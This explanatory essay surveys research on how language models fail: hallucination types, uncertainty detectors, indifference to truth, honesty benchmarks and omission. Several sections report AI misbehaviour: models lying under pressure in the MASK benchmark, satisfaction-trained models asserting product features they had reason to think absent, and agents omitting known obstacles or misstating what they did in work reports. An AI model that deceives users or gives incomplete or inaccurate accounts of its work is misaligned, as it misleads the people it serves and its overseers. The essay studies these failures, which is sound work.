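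They then took the questions a model had answered correctly every time and changed the text around them. Some changes were mild, such as adding an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", after which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The models got between 4% and 24% of these known facts wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. Prompts that opened with three falsely answered questions caused the most errors.

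A stricter method rewords the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it usually supplies the fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. The model "knows" the fact only if it usually answers four further questions correctly, two in each direction. For example, two ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

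The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Ignorance was a much bigger problem for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and a growing share of the remaining errors were about facts the model had encoded.

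Researchers can also test for knowledge by probing a model's activations. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found the correct answer there while the model was writing a wrong one. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct reply, because the model may be unable to use what the probe finds.

### Errors that survive every rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with three different instructions and five settings for randomness. None of these changes adds any information. If any combination produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

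If no combination works, Kim and colleagues call the error a "confabulation", a word that other researchers use quite differently. "Recoverable" and "persistent" are clearer names for the two types. If the model never answers a question correctly but admits doubt at least once, they put the question in a third group, expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.

They ran the procedure on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions from two standard collections. The table shows the results for ten paraphrases, first without and then with a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

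| Share of wrongly answered questions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instructions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the "I don't know" instruction added | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Users would not necessarily see these rates, because Kim and colleagues assembled the questions to cover all the categories. The fall from 36% to 4% is also less dramatic than it looks, because a single "I don't know" under any wording moved a question out of the persistent group. The models may still have given a confident wrong answer most of the time. The recoverable share could not have fallen, because the extra instruction only gave the models another chance to be right.

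Counting a model as knowing an answer if it gets it right once is a generous standard. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings give it 150 attempts at each question. If those attempts were independent, a model that guessed correctly 2% of the time would be right at least once on 95% of questions. They aren't independent, and both models did better than 2% on the typical recoverable question, with Gemma correct on 17% of the wordings and Llama on 13%. Still, a model that is right on one wording in six knows the answer only in a weak sense.

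Most benchmarks report a single error rate that combines false answers from ignorance with false answers despite knowledge. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also found that 11% of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge without checking whether rewording the question would have been enough.

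Pooling the errors can also make a detector look better than it is, because some of the errors it catches may be on questions where the model would have admitted doubt itself. The seven uncertainty-based detectors in the study scored the expressed-uncertainty group highest, at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones.

### Semantic entropy and what it misses

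Many such detectors look for disagreement between repeated answers. An important early version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It needs no list of correct answers. The software asks a model the same question about ten times and groups the replies by meaning, putting two replies together if each implies the other. "Ghent" and "They signed it in Ghent" belong in one group. If a share pᵢ of the replies falls in group i, the semantic entropy is

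SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose that six of ten replies mean Ghent, three mean Paris and one means London. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90. Other sets of replies give different values:

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean Ghent | 0 |
| Six Ghent, three Paris, one London | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| All mean Paris | 0 |

The grouping matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. Ten differently phrased versions of "Ghent" would have an entropy of 2.30 if the software counted each sentence separately, even though they all give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning.

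The last row of the table shows the formula's limitation. It measures agreement, not truth, so a model that always says Ghent gets the same perfect score as one that always says Paris. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not suit consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that when a model gives a wrong answer despite having the right one stored, it is often still certain. They again took questions that models could answer reliably and put them in new settings, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain, and filters based on uncertainty missed many of them.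 With more natural prompts, *HACK* reports a similar range, 9% to 43%.

Any confidence threshold will misclassify some answers, so the confident errors could be random slips. To check, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues compared the confident errors from two different prompts. For the model Mistral on one set of trivia questions, 28% of the combined errors appeared under both prompts, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. That is too much overlap to be chance. The models were small ones from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

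We therefore can't tell from a model's certainty whether it gave a false answer out of ignorance or despite knowing the right one, since it can be sure or unsure in either case. Kim and colleagues similarly found that, without the "I don't know" instruction, uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable ones.

### Two nearly opposite meanings of "confabulation"

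Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a recoverable error and say that a confabulation is not one, so the two papers' definitions conflict, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both.

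The two meanings of "confabulation" overlap. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it never gave the right one, however the question was worded, its answers would be confabulations in both senses.

Both papers attribute confabulation to missing knowledge, though Kim and colleagues (2026) also include knowledge the model has but can't access. The papers differ in the symptoms they look for. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) expect a model that lacks the knowledge to give inconsistent answers, while Kim and colleagues expect it never to give the correct one. The 2024 paper can therefore report a good detector of confabulations, and the 2026 paper can say that detectors miss them, without contradiction. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still uses the word for unstable answers, so readers have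 to check each paper's definition.

### A signal that a name is familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal process that determines whether a model answers or declines. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2, one component became active at names the model had facts about, such as Michael Jordan or the film *12 Angry Men*. Another became active at altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

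Changing these signals changed the model's behavior. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter version, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. It also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's influence from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Amplifying the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to answer about. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

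This is good causal evidence because the researchers altered the signal rather than only observing it. It shows that a model missing a fact gives a false answer only if it also fails to decline. Because the signal responds to a name rather than a particular fact, a model might recognise a minor politician, lack the politician's date of birth, and answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues did not test that case directly.

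Errors despite knowledge need another explanation, because the model is familiar with the name and knows the fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a common association can override the correct one. In their example, a model must choose between Einstein and Fermi as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The model may ignore the "not" because special relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models made errors at rates from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of the errors were on questions where the model had stated the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

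The two types of error may also differ in the model's internal activations. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right about 50% of the time with mild prompts and 60–70% of the time with prompts containing falsely answered questions, compared with 33% for guessing. The two types of error probably have different causes, but the classifier did not separate them cleanly.

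### Which remedies work on which errors

The two kinds of false answer differ most clearly in how they respond to remedies that add no information. Steering, in the second row, means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards truthful answers.

| Remedy | Study | Errors despite knowledge repaired | Errors from ignorance repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | 9–51% | 1–3% |
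| Steering | *HACK* | 13–21% | 5–7% |
| Uncertainty-based correction | Kim and colleagues | 30% | 4% |
| Written reasoning | Calderon and colleagues | 40–65% | 5–20% |

All four results agree in direction, but part of the gap comes from the method. If a model got a fact right six times out of six under a neutral prompt, almost any change to a bad prompt has a fair chance of restoring the right answer. In the experiments by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise" induced some of the errors, and that same sentence, with a few words added, then repaired some.

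To a similar charge of circularity, Kim and colleagues reply that the methods they tested never saw the paraphrases used for labelling, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything. This answers the charge, but it doesn't rule out that persistent errors simply occur on harder questions, where any remedy would do worse.

Supplying the missing fact should have the opposite effect, correcting errors that come from ignorance and helping less when the model already has the fact, but the evidence so far doesn't show this. In Kim and colleagues' study, the methods that draw on outside knowledge repaired about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, far more than the other methods did, but they repaired recoverable errors even more often. The material they added may not have contained the fact the model lacked, so the study doesn't properly test the prediction. A better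 test would put the correct fact into the prompt for every question and count the remaining errors.

Hu and colleagues give a reason to think some would. They describe someone asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ran from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompts already contained the decisive information, so more facts probably would not have helped. However, these are mistakes in using information, and they may not behave like failures to recall where Oasis first played.

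### Recalling a fact on three tries out of ten

A model may give the right answer on three tries out of ten, or on nine. The three main standards classify these cases differently, even if the rate is the same for every wording:

| Standard for knowing | Right on 3 of 10 tries | Right on 9 of 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Six right answers out of six (Simhi and colleagues) | Usually in between | Known or in between |
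| Right most of the time on each of four questions (Calderon and colleagues) | Not known | Known |
| Right at least once under any condition (Kim and colleagues) | Accessible | Accessible |

Kim and colleagues would classify an error on the three-in-ten fact as a failure despite knowledge, while Calderon and colleagues would classify it as a failure of knowledge. Such an error usually doesn't appear in Simhi and colleagues' data.

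This would matter little if such facts were rare, but *HACK* measures them in a way that makes them look rarer than they are. Its three models got between 94% and 97% of questions either right on all six tries or wrong on all six. The researchers drew the random answers among the six at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If a model gives the right one-word answer a 90% probability and a single wrong one 10%, this setting raises the 90% to almost 99%. The chance of six right answers out of six then rises from 59% to 94%. *HACK* also used only one wording of each question.

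Other results look much more gradual. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from Wikipedia's least visited and most visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts as the popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but without written reasoning it could recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in which a fact had probably appeared in their training data, but when they could pick the answer from a list, they did about as well or better on these questions as on those in the original order. People have similar trouble when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

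Knowing seems to come in degrees, and many errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge may differ only in how easily the model can retrieve the fact. There is still a real difference when the model never learned the fact at all. A model trained last year has no trace of last night's football score, so no rewording of the question can retrieve it.

### Two causes of factual error

Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge are both factual errors. Both fail the deciding test of the six, dissociation from falsehood, because they are always false, while ungrounded answers and mirages can be true. Eliminating false statements would therefore eliminate both types. An ordinary fact-check also catches both, and the additional tests only show why the answer was wrong.

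Ignorance and failed recall are therefore two causes of the same failure mode, just as a flat battery and a corroded contact can each silence a smoke alarm. Distinguishing the two causes still helps an engineer choose a repair.

Ignorance doesn't always produce a false answer, since a model that has never learned about Ghent may guess correctly or decline to answer. This shows only that a cause can be present without its usual effect. If the lucky guess is a failure at all, it is a failure of grounding, because nothing supports the answer.

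*HACK* makes the stronger claim that errors despite knowledge are "dishonest", because the output conflicts with what the model has stored. A model is dishonest only if it asserts something it represents as false. Llama can answer "polar bear" under one prompt, but this doesn't show that it represented "Arctic fox" as false under another.

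## Indifference to truth, dishonesty and omission

On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell someone what you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement itself can be true. Suppose a castle guide is convinced that a tower dates from 1840 but tells visitors it dates from 1340, because they tip more for medieval buildings. The guide has lied even if historians later find that the tower does date from 1340.

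Dishonesty and factual error therefore break different rules, and a speaker can break one without breaking the other. Researchers have looked for dishonesty in language models, but some philosophers think the models are better described as indifferent to truth.

### Liars and bullshitters

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit in a 1986 essay. Suppose a second guide doesn't know or care how old the tower is, and says 1340 because it suits the armour by the door. The first guide has to keep track of what he believes is true so that he can lead visitors away from it, but the second ignores the truth. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt observes that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter may not mislead anyone about the facts, but does mislead them about what he is doing. The visitors assume the second guide is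 reporting a date, but he is only entertaining them.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They don't require a bullshitter to be hiding anything. In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that. Hicks and colleagues call speech without concern for truth "hard" bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead people about their own agenda, and "soft" bullshit otherwise.

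They argue that a chatbot produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has intentions. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they are presumably the ones its design suggests, and its developers designed it to produce text like a person's. True sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but so will a good bullshitter. Either way, it is as indifferent to truth when its answers are true as when they are false.

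Neither rocks nor language models intend to convey truths, but Hicks and colleagues argue that only the models can be called bullshitters, because they produce sentences that look like attempts to inform. That seems right, but their claim that models aren't designed for accuracy is weaker than it was in 2024. Developers now reward many outputs for passing a program's check, so they do partly design models for accuracy. Hicks and colleagues could answer that rewarding right answers doesn't make a model care about truth. But if no training could do that, then "bullshit" describes language models in general and can't distinguish their bad answers from their good ones.

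In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject three metaphors taken from talk about human minds: hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting. The preprint criticises all three, while the version in the journal *Synthese* concentrates on hallucinating and bullshitting. Pantsar and Fabry use conceptual metaphor theory, which treats a metaphor as a way of understanding one subject through another, as when people think of time as money and talk about saving, spending and wasting it. They conclude that the three metaphors don't improve anyone's understanding of chatbots' factual mistakes. They ask defenders to justify the metaphors, and ask what anyone would lose by giving them up.

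"Bullshitting" suggests someone who could have checked a fact and didn't bother, which describes a program poorly. But Pantsar and Fabry judge the metaphors by how well they explain factual mistakes, while Hicks and colleagues meant theirs to cover true answers too. We still need a way to describe true answers given without regard to the truth. A plain description would do, such as "the model's claims don't depend on what it has stored about the facts", and researchers can measure that dependence.

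### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure it by comparing two things. One is the probability p that a model gives to a statement, which they take from the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. The other is what the model claims about the same statement when it talks to a user. They call the result the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

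Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average p of those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the values of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the usual correlation, adapted for when one of the two variables is yes or no. The index is close to 0 if the model's claims follow its probabilities and close to 1 if they are mostly unrelated to them.

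Suppose a model advises shoppers about four phones, and the probabilities it gives to their having 5G are 0.9 for phone A, 0.7 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. These have a standard deviation of 0.316. In fact, A, B and D have 5G and C doesn't. If the model tells shoppers exactly that, then μ₁ is 0.567, μ₀ is 0.3 and q is 0.75. This makes r equal to 0.267/0.316 × 0.433, or 0.37, and the index is 0.63. Other sets of claims give different results:

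| Phones the model claims have 5G | r | Bullshit Index | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| C and D | −0.95 | 0.05 | 3 |
| All four | undefined | undefined | 1 |

In the first row the model's claims match its probabilities, but it makes a factual error because it was wrong about phone D. In the second row it makes no factual error, but only because the phone it recommended does have 5G, which it had given a 10% chance. The formula ignores which phones really have 5G, so indifference in this sense is separate from factual error. The third row describes a systematic liar, whose index is as low as the honest model's. Frankfurt would expect this, since a liar pays attention to the truth. Liang and colleagues distinguish the liar from the honest model by the sign of r.

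The last row shows a gap in the index. A model that says yes about every phone is as indifferent as it could be, but μ₀ is then an average of nothing, and the formula has no value. (Four phones are also far too few for a real measurement.)

Liang and colleagues used the index to study training on human feedback. They tested small Llama models in 1,200 shopping scenarios, before and after training that rewarded the models for satisfying users. In each scenario, a user wants an item with some feature, and the model has private information about the cheapest item. The researchers varied whether that information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest item had the feature.

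| The model's private information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training had little effect on the model's grasp of the facts but made it less committed to reporting them. Users were happier, and more than 80% of the replies got the top rating.

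Factual errors rose along with indifference, so the experiment doesn't show one changing without the other. It does suggest that more knowledge wouldn't help much, because in the bottom row the model had the right answer in its instructions and usually claimed the opposite. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and not all developers reward immediate satisfaction, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. The probability of a first token is also a rough measure of what a model has stored.

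### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests that developers call honesty tests measure knowledge instead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's answer under pressure (S), its answer without pressure (B, its "belief"), and the truth (T). The model is inaccurate if B differs from T. It lies if S differs from B and it intends someone to believe S.

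Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that a model could misstate. One example on Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public ranking page, is whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at San Diego Zoo. The researchers ask the model about the fact directly three times, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a human-written prompt designed to encourage lying, such as a request for a press statement that would be more favorable if the fact were different. Another language model then identifies which version of the fact each response asserts, and a program compares the versions. The full procedure matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases.

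A model can get a fact right in one setting and wrong in another without being dishonest, as errors despite knowledge show. MASK provides stronger evidence of lying because it requires the model to answer neutral questions consistently, then gives it a motive to contradict those answers. But MASK builds the intent to deceive into its scenarios and doesn't check whether the model has that intent. Some prompts, including about half of those in the disinformation category, also explicitly request the falsehood. A model that complies helps mislead other people, but it may not be misleading the person who asked.

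Ren and colleagues found that in early 2025, leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If dishonesty were a form of factual error, it should have fallen as accuracy rose.

Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie, so evasive replies and cases in which the model had no stable belief count as honest. A small model that knows little has fewer beliefs to contradict, and a model that knew nothing would score 100%.

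Newer models lie much less on this test. The highest score in the ranking, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.28%. When they reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.13%. The larger Claude Opus 4 scored only 87.87%, so size doesn't explain the improvement. Training choices probably do, as Ren and colleagues suspected. But according to Scale Labs, evasion and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses, so a score of 95% doesn't mean a model told the truth 95% of the time.

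### Leaving things out

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to analyse a shop's sales for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the file for 2024 is missing. The agent uses the other two files and reports, "Sales were 4% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Most of the growth came from online orders." Both sentences are true and follow from the files, so the report is accurate and grounded. But it doesn't mention the missing file, so the shop's owner may plan next year's stock without knowing that the analysis left out 2024.

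OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the accompanying safety report, which describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

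The models' work improved over the same period. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. These tests don't measure factual accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but omission clearly doesn't disappear just because a model becomes more capable. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The instructions can't give the model information about a missing file, so they must change what it reports.

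An earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a related problem. OpenAI cancelled its planned October release, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives as one reason that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. That description covers false reports as well as incomplete ones, so this is a less clear case of omission than the missing file.

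Some omissions are harder than others to treat as hidden falsehoods. If the agent writes "Here is the analysis you asked for", it suggests that the analysis is complete, which is arguably untrue. The two sentences about sales are harder to treat this way. They may leave the owner with a false impression, but a fact-checker could check every line of the report and find no error. To find the failure, someone has to compare the report with a record of what the agent did.

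A model can also make fewer factual errors by omitting more. A report with twenty statements has twenty chances to be wrong, while one that says only "Sales rose" has one. Training that penalised only false statements could therefore encourage a model to leave things out.

Ren and colleagues deliberately limited MASK to explicit falsehoods, so it doesn't detect dishonesty by omission. A model that withholds the truth counts as evasive, and its score doesn't suffer. The philosopher Johann Fichte took nearly the opposite view. He thought that a man in a wig was lying if he let someone go on believing it was his own hair.

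Fichte's standard is too strict for reports, since every report leaves out almost everything. Nobody would complain that the agent didn't mention the size of the files or the colour of the shop's logo. Leaving something out is a failure only if the reader needed it, and people will disagree about borderline cases. A missing year is an easy case, but a missing afternoon may not matter. An omission is more serious the more the reader needed the information, but a more serious omission doesn't make the report more false.

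Omission can do more damage than false statements. Liang and colleagues studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and says nothing about its risks. They estimated how much each of four misleading habits reduced the value that shoppers got from their choices, with the other three held constant. Before training on user satisfaction, paltering reduced that value by 0.49 and unverified claims reduced it by 0.58. After training, paltering reduced it by 0.89 and unverified claims by 0.53, so paltering had become the most harmful of the four. The labels behind these figures are not very reliable, because people who judged the same replies agreed only slightly more often than chance.

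### Plausibility in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the broadest claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They coined "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something although nobody has judged it. A search engine leaves the user to weigh the documents it returns, whereas a chatbot returns a finished answer that seems to have been weighed already.

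They argue that a model generates true and false continuations in the same way, with nothing to mark the difference. They then compare human judgement with a model's processing in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each:

| Fault line | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation | Cut text into tokens |
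| Experience | Draw on memories and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have feelings and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake | Predict the next token |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and persists even when a system is accurate. This distinguishes it from factual error, but it also means epistemia can't explain why one answer fails and another doesn't. Suppose a chatbot gives one user the right date for the Treaty of Ghent and another user the wrong one. On their account, the chatbot evaluated neither answer, so both have the same defect, even though only one was a failure. Researchers can compare ungrounded answers with grounded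 ones, but they can't make a similar comparison for epistemia because every language model output has it.

They could reply that the right answer was also a failure, because the user accepted it without good reason. But a device's lack of judgement doesn't show that its user lacks good reason to trust it. People can know the time from a working clock, which has no beliefs, because the clock is reliable and they have good reason to rely on it. Whether a chatbot's user is in a similar position depends on how reliable the chatbot is on that subject and what the user knows about its record.

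They also offer evidence about users. People tend to find fluent, confident statements more credible. Jurors in a mock trial, for example, rated confident witnesses as more expert. In a later experiment, people at first believed a very confident eyewitness over a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. This is a good reason to worry about chatbots, but if experience changes how people respond, the harm isn't a fixed result of the model's architecture.

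### Whether a model can decline to answer

Researchers can test one of the seven fault lines, the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models have a "structural inability not to produce an answer". The claim is trivially true if any output counts as an answer, since a model has to output something. But a model can output "I don't know", so the substantive claim is that models can't decline to answer when they lack the answer.

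The AA-Omniscience test, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

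Suppose each model lacks the right answer to 400 questions. A model with a 59% rate gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 times, while one with a 4% rate gives 16 and declines 384 times. The effort settings weren't all the same, so this isn't a strict ranking. But all four systems are language models that predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another.

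Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words are only a linguistic construction and don't report an internal signal of confidence. The guessing rates alone can't refute this, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. The signal for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues altered is better evidence against it. The signal is crude, but it is an internal state that affects whether the model declines to answer, and according to the theory of epistemia, no such state should exist.

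Another reply to the theory is that people and models differ here only in calibration. Any reasoner with limited evidence needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as answering only above a certain level of confidence. People learn where to set that level from the consequences of their mistakes, and models get it from statistical patterns, but both follow the same sort of rule, some better than others. This fits the guessing rates well, because they vary between models as a difference in calibration would. It explains much less about the other fault lines, since a well-calibrated model still has no body and nothing at stake.

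Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject the reply, since they say epistemia persists when outputs are "accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". That means only evidence about a model's internal workings, not its behaviour, could count against their theory, and such evidence on metacognition already does.

### The model and the people around it

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model considered without its search tools, the people who read its output or the organisations that decide what to do with it. Many of the strengths credited to the person belong to the person's surroundings. Individuals are often overconfident and defend views they hold for bad reasons, and science copes with this through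 written records, replication and hostile reviewers.

Cabitza and Colombo also doubt that the seven stages correspond at all. The movement of a pen and an understanding of the legal argument written with it are different parts of the same activity. The first isn't a poor version of the second, and studying the pen wouldn't reveal whether the argument is sound. Similarly, a telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does, but astronomers gain knowledge with it because they know how to check and interpret what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo conclude that whether anyone has judged an answer properly depends on the whole practice in which people use it. They don't conclude that a model understands what it writes.

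Mathematics gives an example of unusually strict checking. Suppose a language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, however plausible it looks. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to decide whether the model judged its own work.

On this view, epistemia is a property of only some uses of a model. Suppose two nurses ask a chatbot for the dose of a drug and get the same correct answer. One checks it against the hospital's dosing table, and the other gives the injection straight away because the answer sounds authoritative. Only the second nurse let plausibility replace judgement. That is a failure even though the dose was right, and it can happen as easily with a confident colleague as with a chatbot.

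## The objection that the difference is only one of scale

A sceptic can accept every case so far and still think that language models fail in only one way. On this view, every failure is text that doesn't fit the facts, by a little or a lot, and a failure involving a missing X-ray or an ignored document is just a severe example of the same error.

"Scale" can mean three things here. The first is the size of an error, or how frequent, far from the truth, confident or harmful it is. The second is the size of the model, usually counted in parameters (its adjustable weights) or in the computation used to train it. The third is the measuring scale, such as marking answers right or wrong or recording the probability the model gave to the right answer. The sceptic's claim is about the size of errors, but the evidence for it often comes from comparing larger and smaller models or from changing the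 measuring scale. Such evidence doesn't automatically support a claim about the size of errors.

### One cause for every false answer

If all of a model's failures had a single cause, they might seem to be a single kind of failure. The best candidate for such a cause comes from the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who derive false output from mistakes on the easier task of telling valid statements from errors.

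They imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements like those in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. If E is the set of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of quiz items the model gets wrong, and err the share of errors in what it writes. Then

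err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

In the proof, if the model puts an error above the threshold, it writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|. If it puts valid statements below the threshold, calibration requires it to produce statements below the threshold about as often as they appear in the training text. The few valid statements there can make up only a little of that output, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the quiz.

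Suppose a model gives the correct birthday for 80 people out of 100 and, for the other 20, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels them all errors. This mislabels the true dates, which are half of the items about those 20 people, or 10% of the quiz. Each question has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the first correction is 2/364, and δ is zero. By the theorem, the model must give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time. The actual rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

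A related result estimates a model's minimum error rate from the training text alone. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model with only pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations seen only once to approximate the chance that the next one will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear just once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen and can't work out from a pattern. The guaranteed minimum is lower for small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, correction terms reduce it from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, and to about 19% with a billion.

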